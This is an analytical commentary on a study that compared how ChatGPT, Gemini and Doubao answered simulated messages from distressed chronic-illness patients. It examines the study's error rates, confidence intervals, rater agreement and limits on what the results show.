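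Xiao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological support for depression and anxiety across chronic illness contexts*, compared ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, a chatbot from ByteDance. They wrote 20 messages from imaginary distressed patients with type 2 diabetes or chronic hives, and sent each to all three chatbots. Two medically trained raters graded the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them, and a third settled any disagreements that discussion didn't resolve.

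| Chatbot | Replies with a major error | 95% interval for the error rate | Replies rated appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0 of 20 | 0 to 14% (one-sided) | 90% |
| Gemini | 2 of 20 | 1% to 32% | 75% |
| Doubao | 3 of 20 | 3% to 38% | 55% |

This study's definition of an error is a strength because it includes both harmful advice and failing to recommend professional help when the patient needs it. In three of the five errors, the assistant wrongly blamed physical or illness-related symptoms on psychological causes, and in the other two it failed to recommend enough help. None involved unsafe advice about medication or treatment.

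The error counts are much too small to rank the chatbots. ChatGPT made no major errors, but that result is compatible with a true rate of one in seven replies. Even the largest difference, three errors against none, would give a p-value of 0.25 in an exact McNemar test. Xiao and colleagues recognised this and didn't test the differences in major errors, although their abstract gives the rates as 0%, 10% and 15% without confidence intervals.

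The 20 messages were also related, because they were two versions each of ten situations. If a chatbot always did equally well on both versions, the upper limit for ChatGPT would be 26% instead of 14%. Xiao and colleagues resent all the messages three days later, and ChatGPT again made no major errors. They rightly kept these replies out of the main comparison, since a chatbot's answer to a repeated question is weak evidence of how it would handle a different one.

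For major errors, the raters' kappa before they settled disagreements was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 0.91. This is high for a rare event, but kappa doesn't measure how many errors both raters missed. If the two raters together caught 70% of major errors, the upper limit for ChatGPT would rise from 14% to 20%, even if the messages were unrelated.

None of these rates applies to ordinary users, who have longer and messier conversations. The researchers excluded suicidal intent and other emergencies, where a bad reply could do the most harm. They recorded the model names and access dates, but the chatbots' public interfaces didn't show the exact versions, so nobody can be sure of repeating the test on the same systems.

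The study gives much better evidence about common weaknesses. ChatGPT's overall ratings were significantly higher than Doubao's, after adjustment for multiple comparisons. Across the three chatbots, the raters judged all 24 replies to mild depression or anxiety appropriate, but only 14 of the 24 replies to moderate cases. Comparing the chatbots' rates of major errors would take a larger study. Even with perfect graders, distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 15% rate would require about 140 unrelated messages per chatbot, if each chatbot received different messages.
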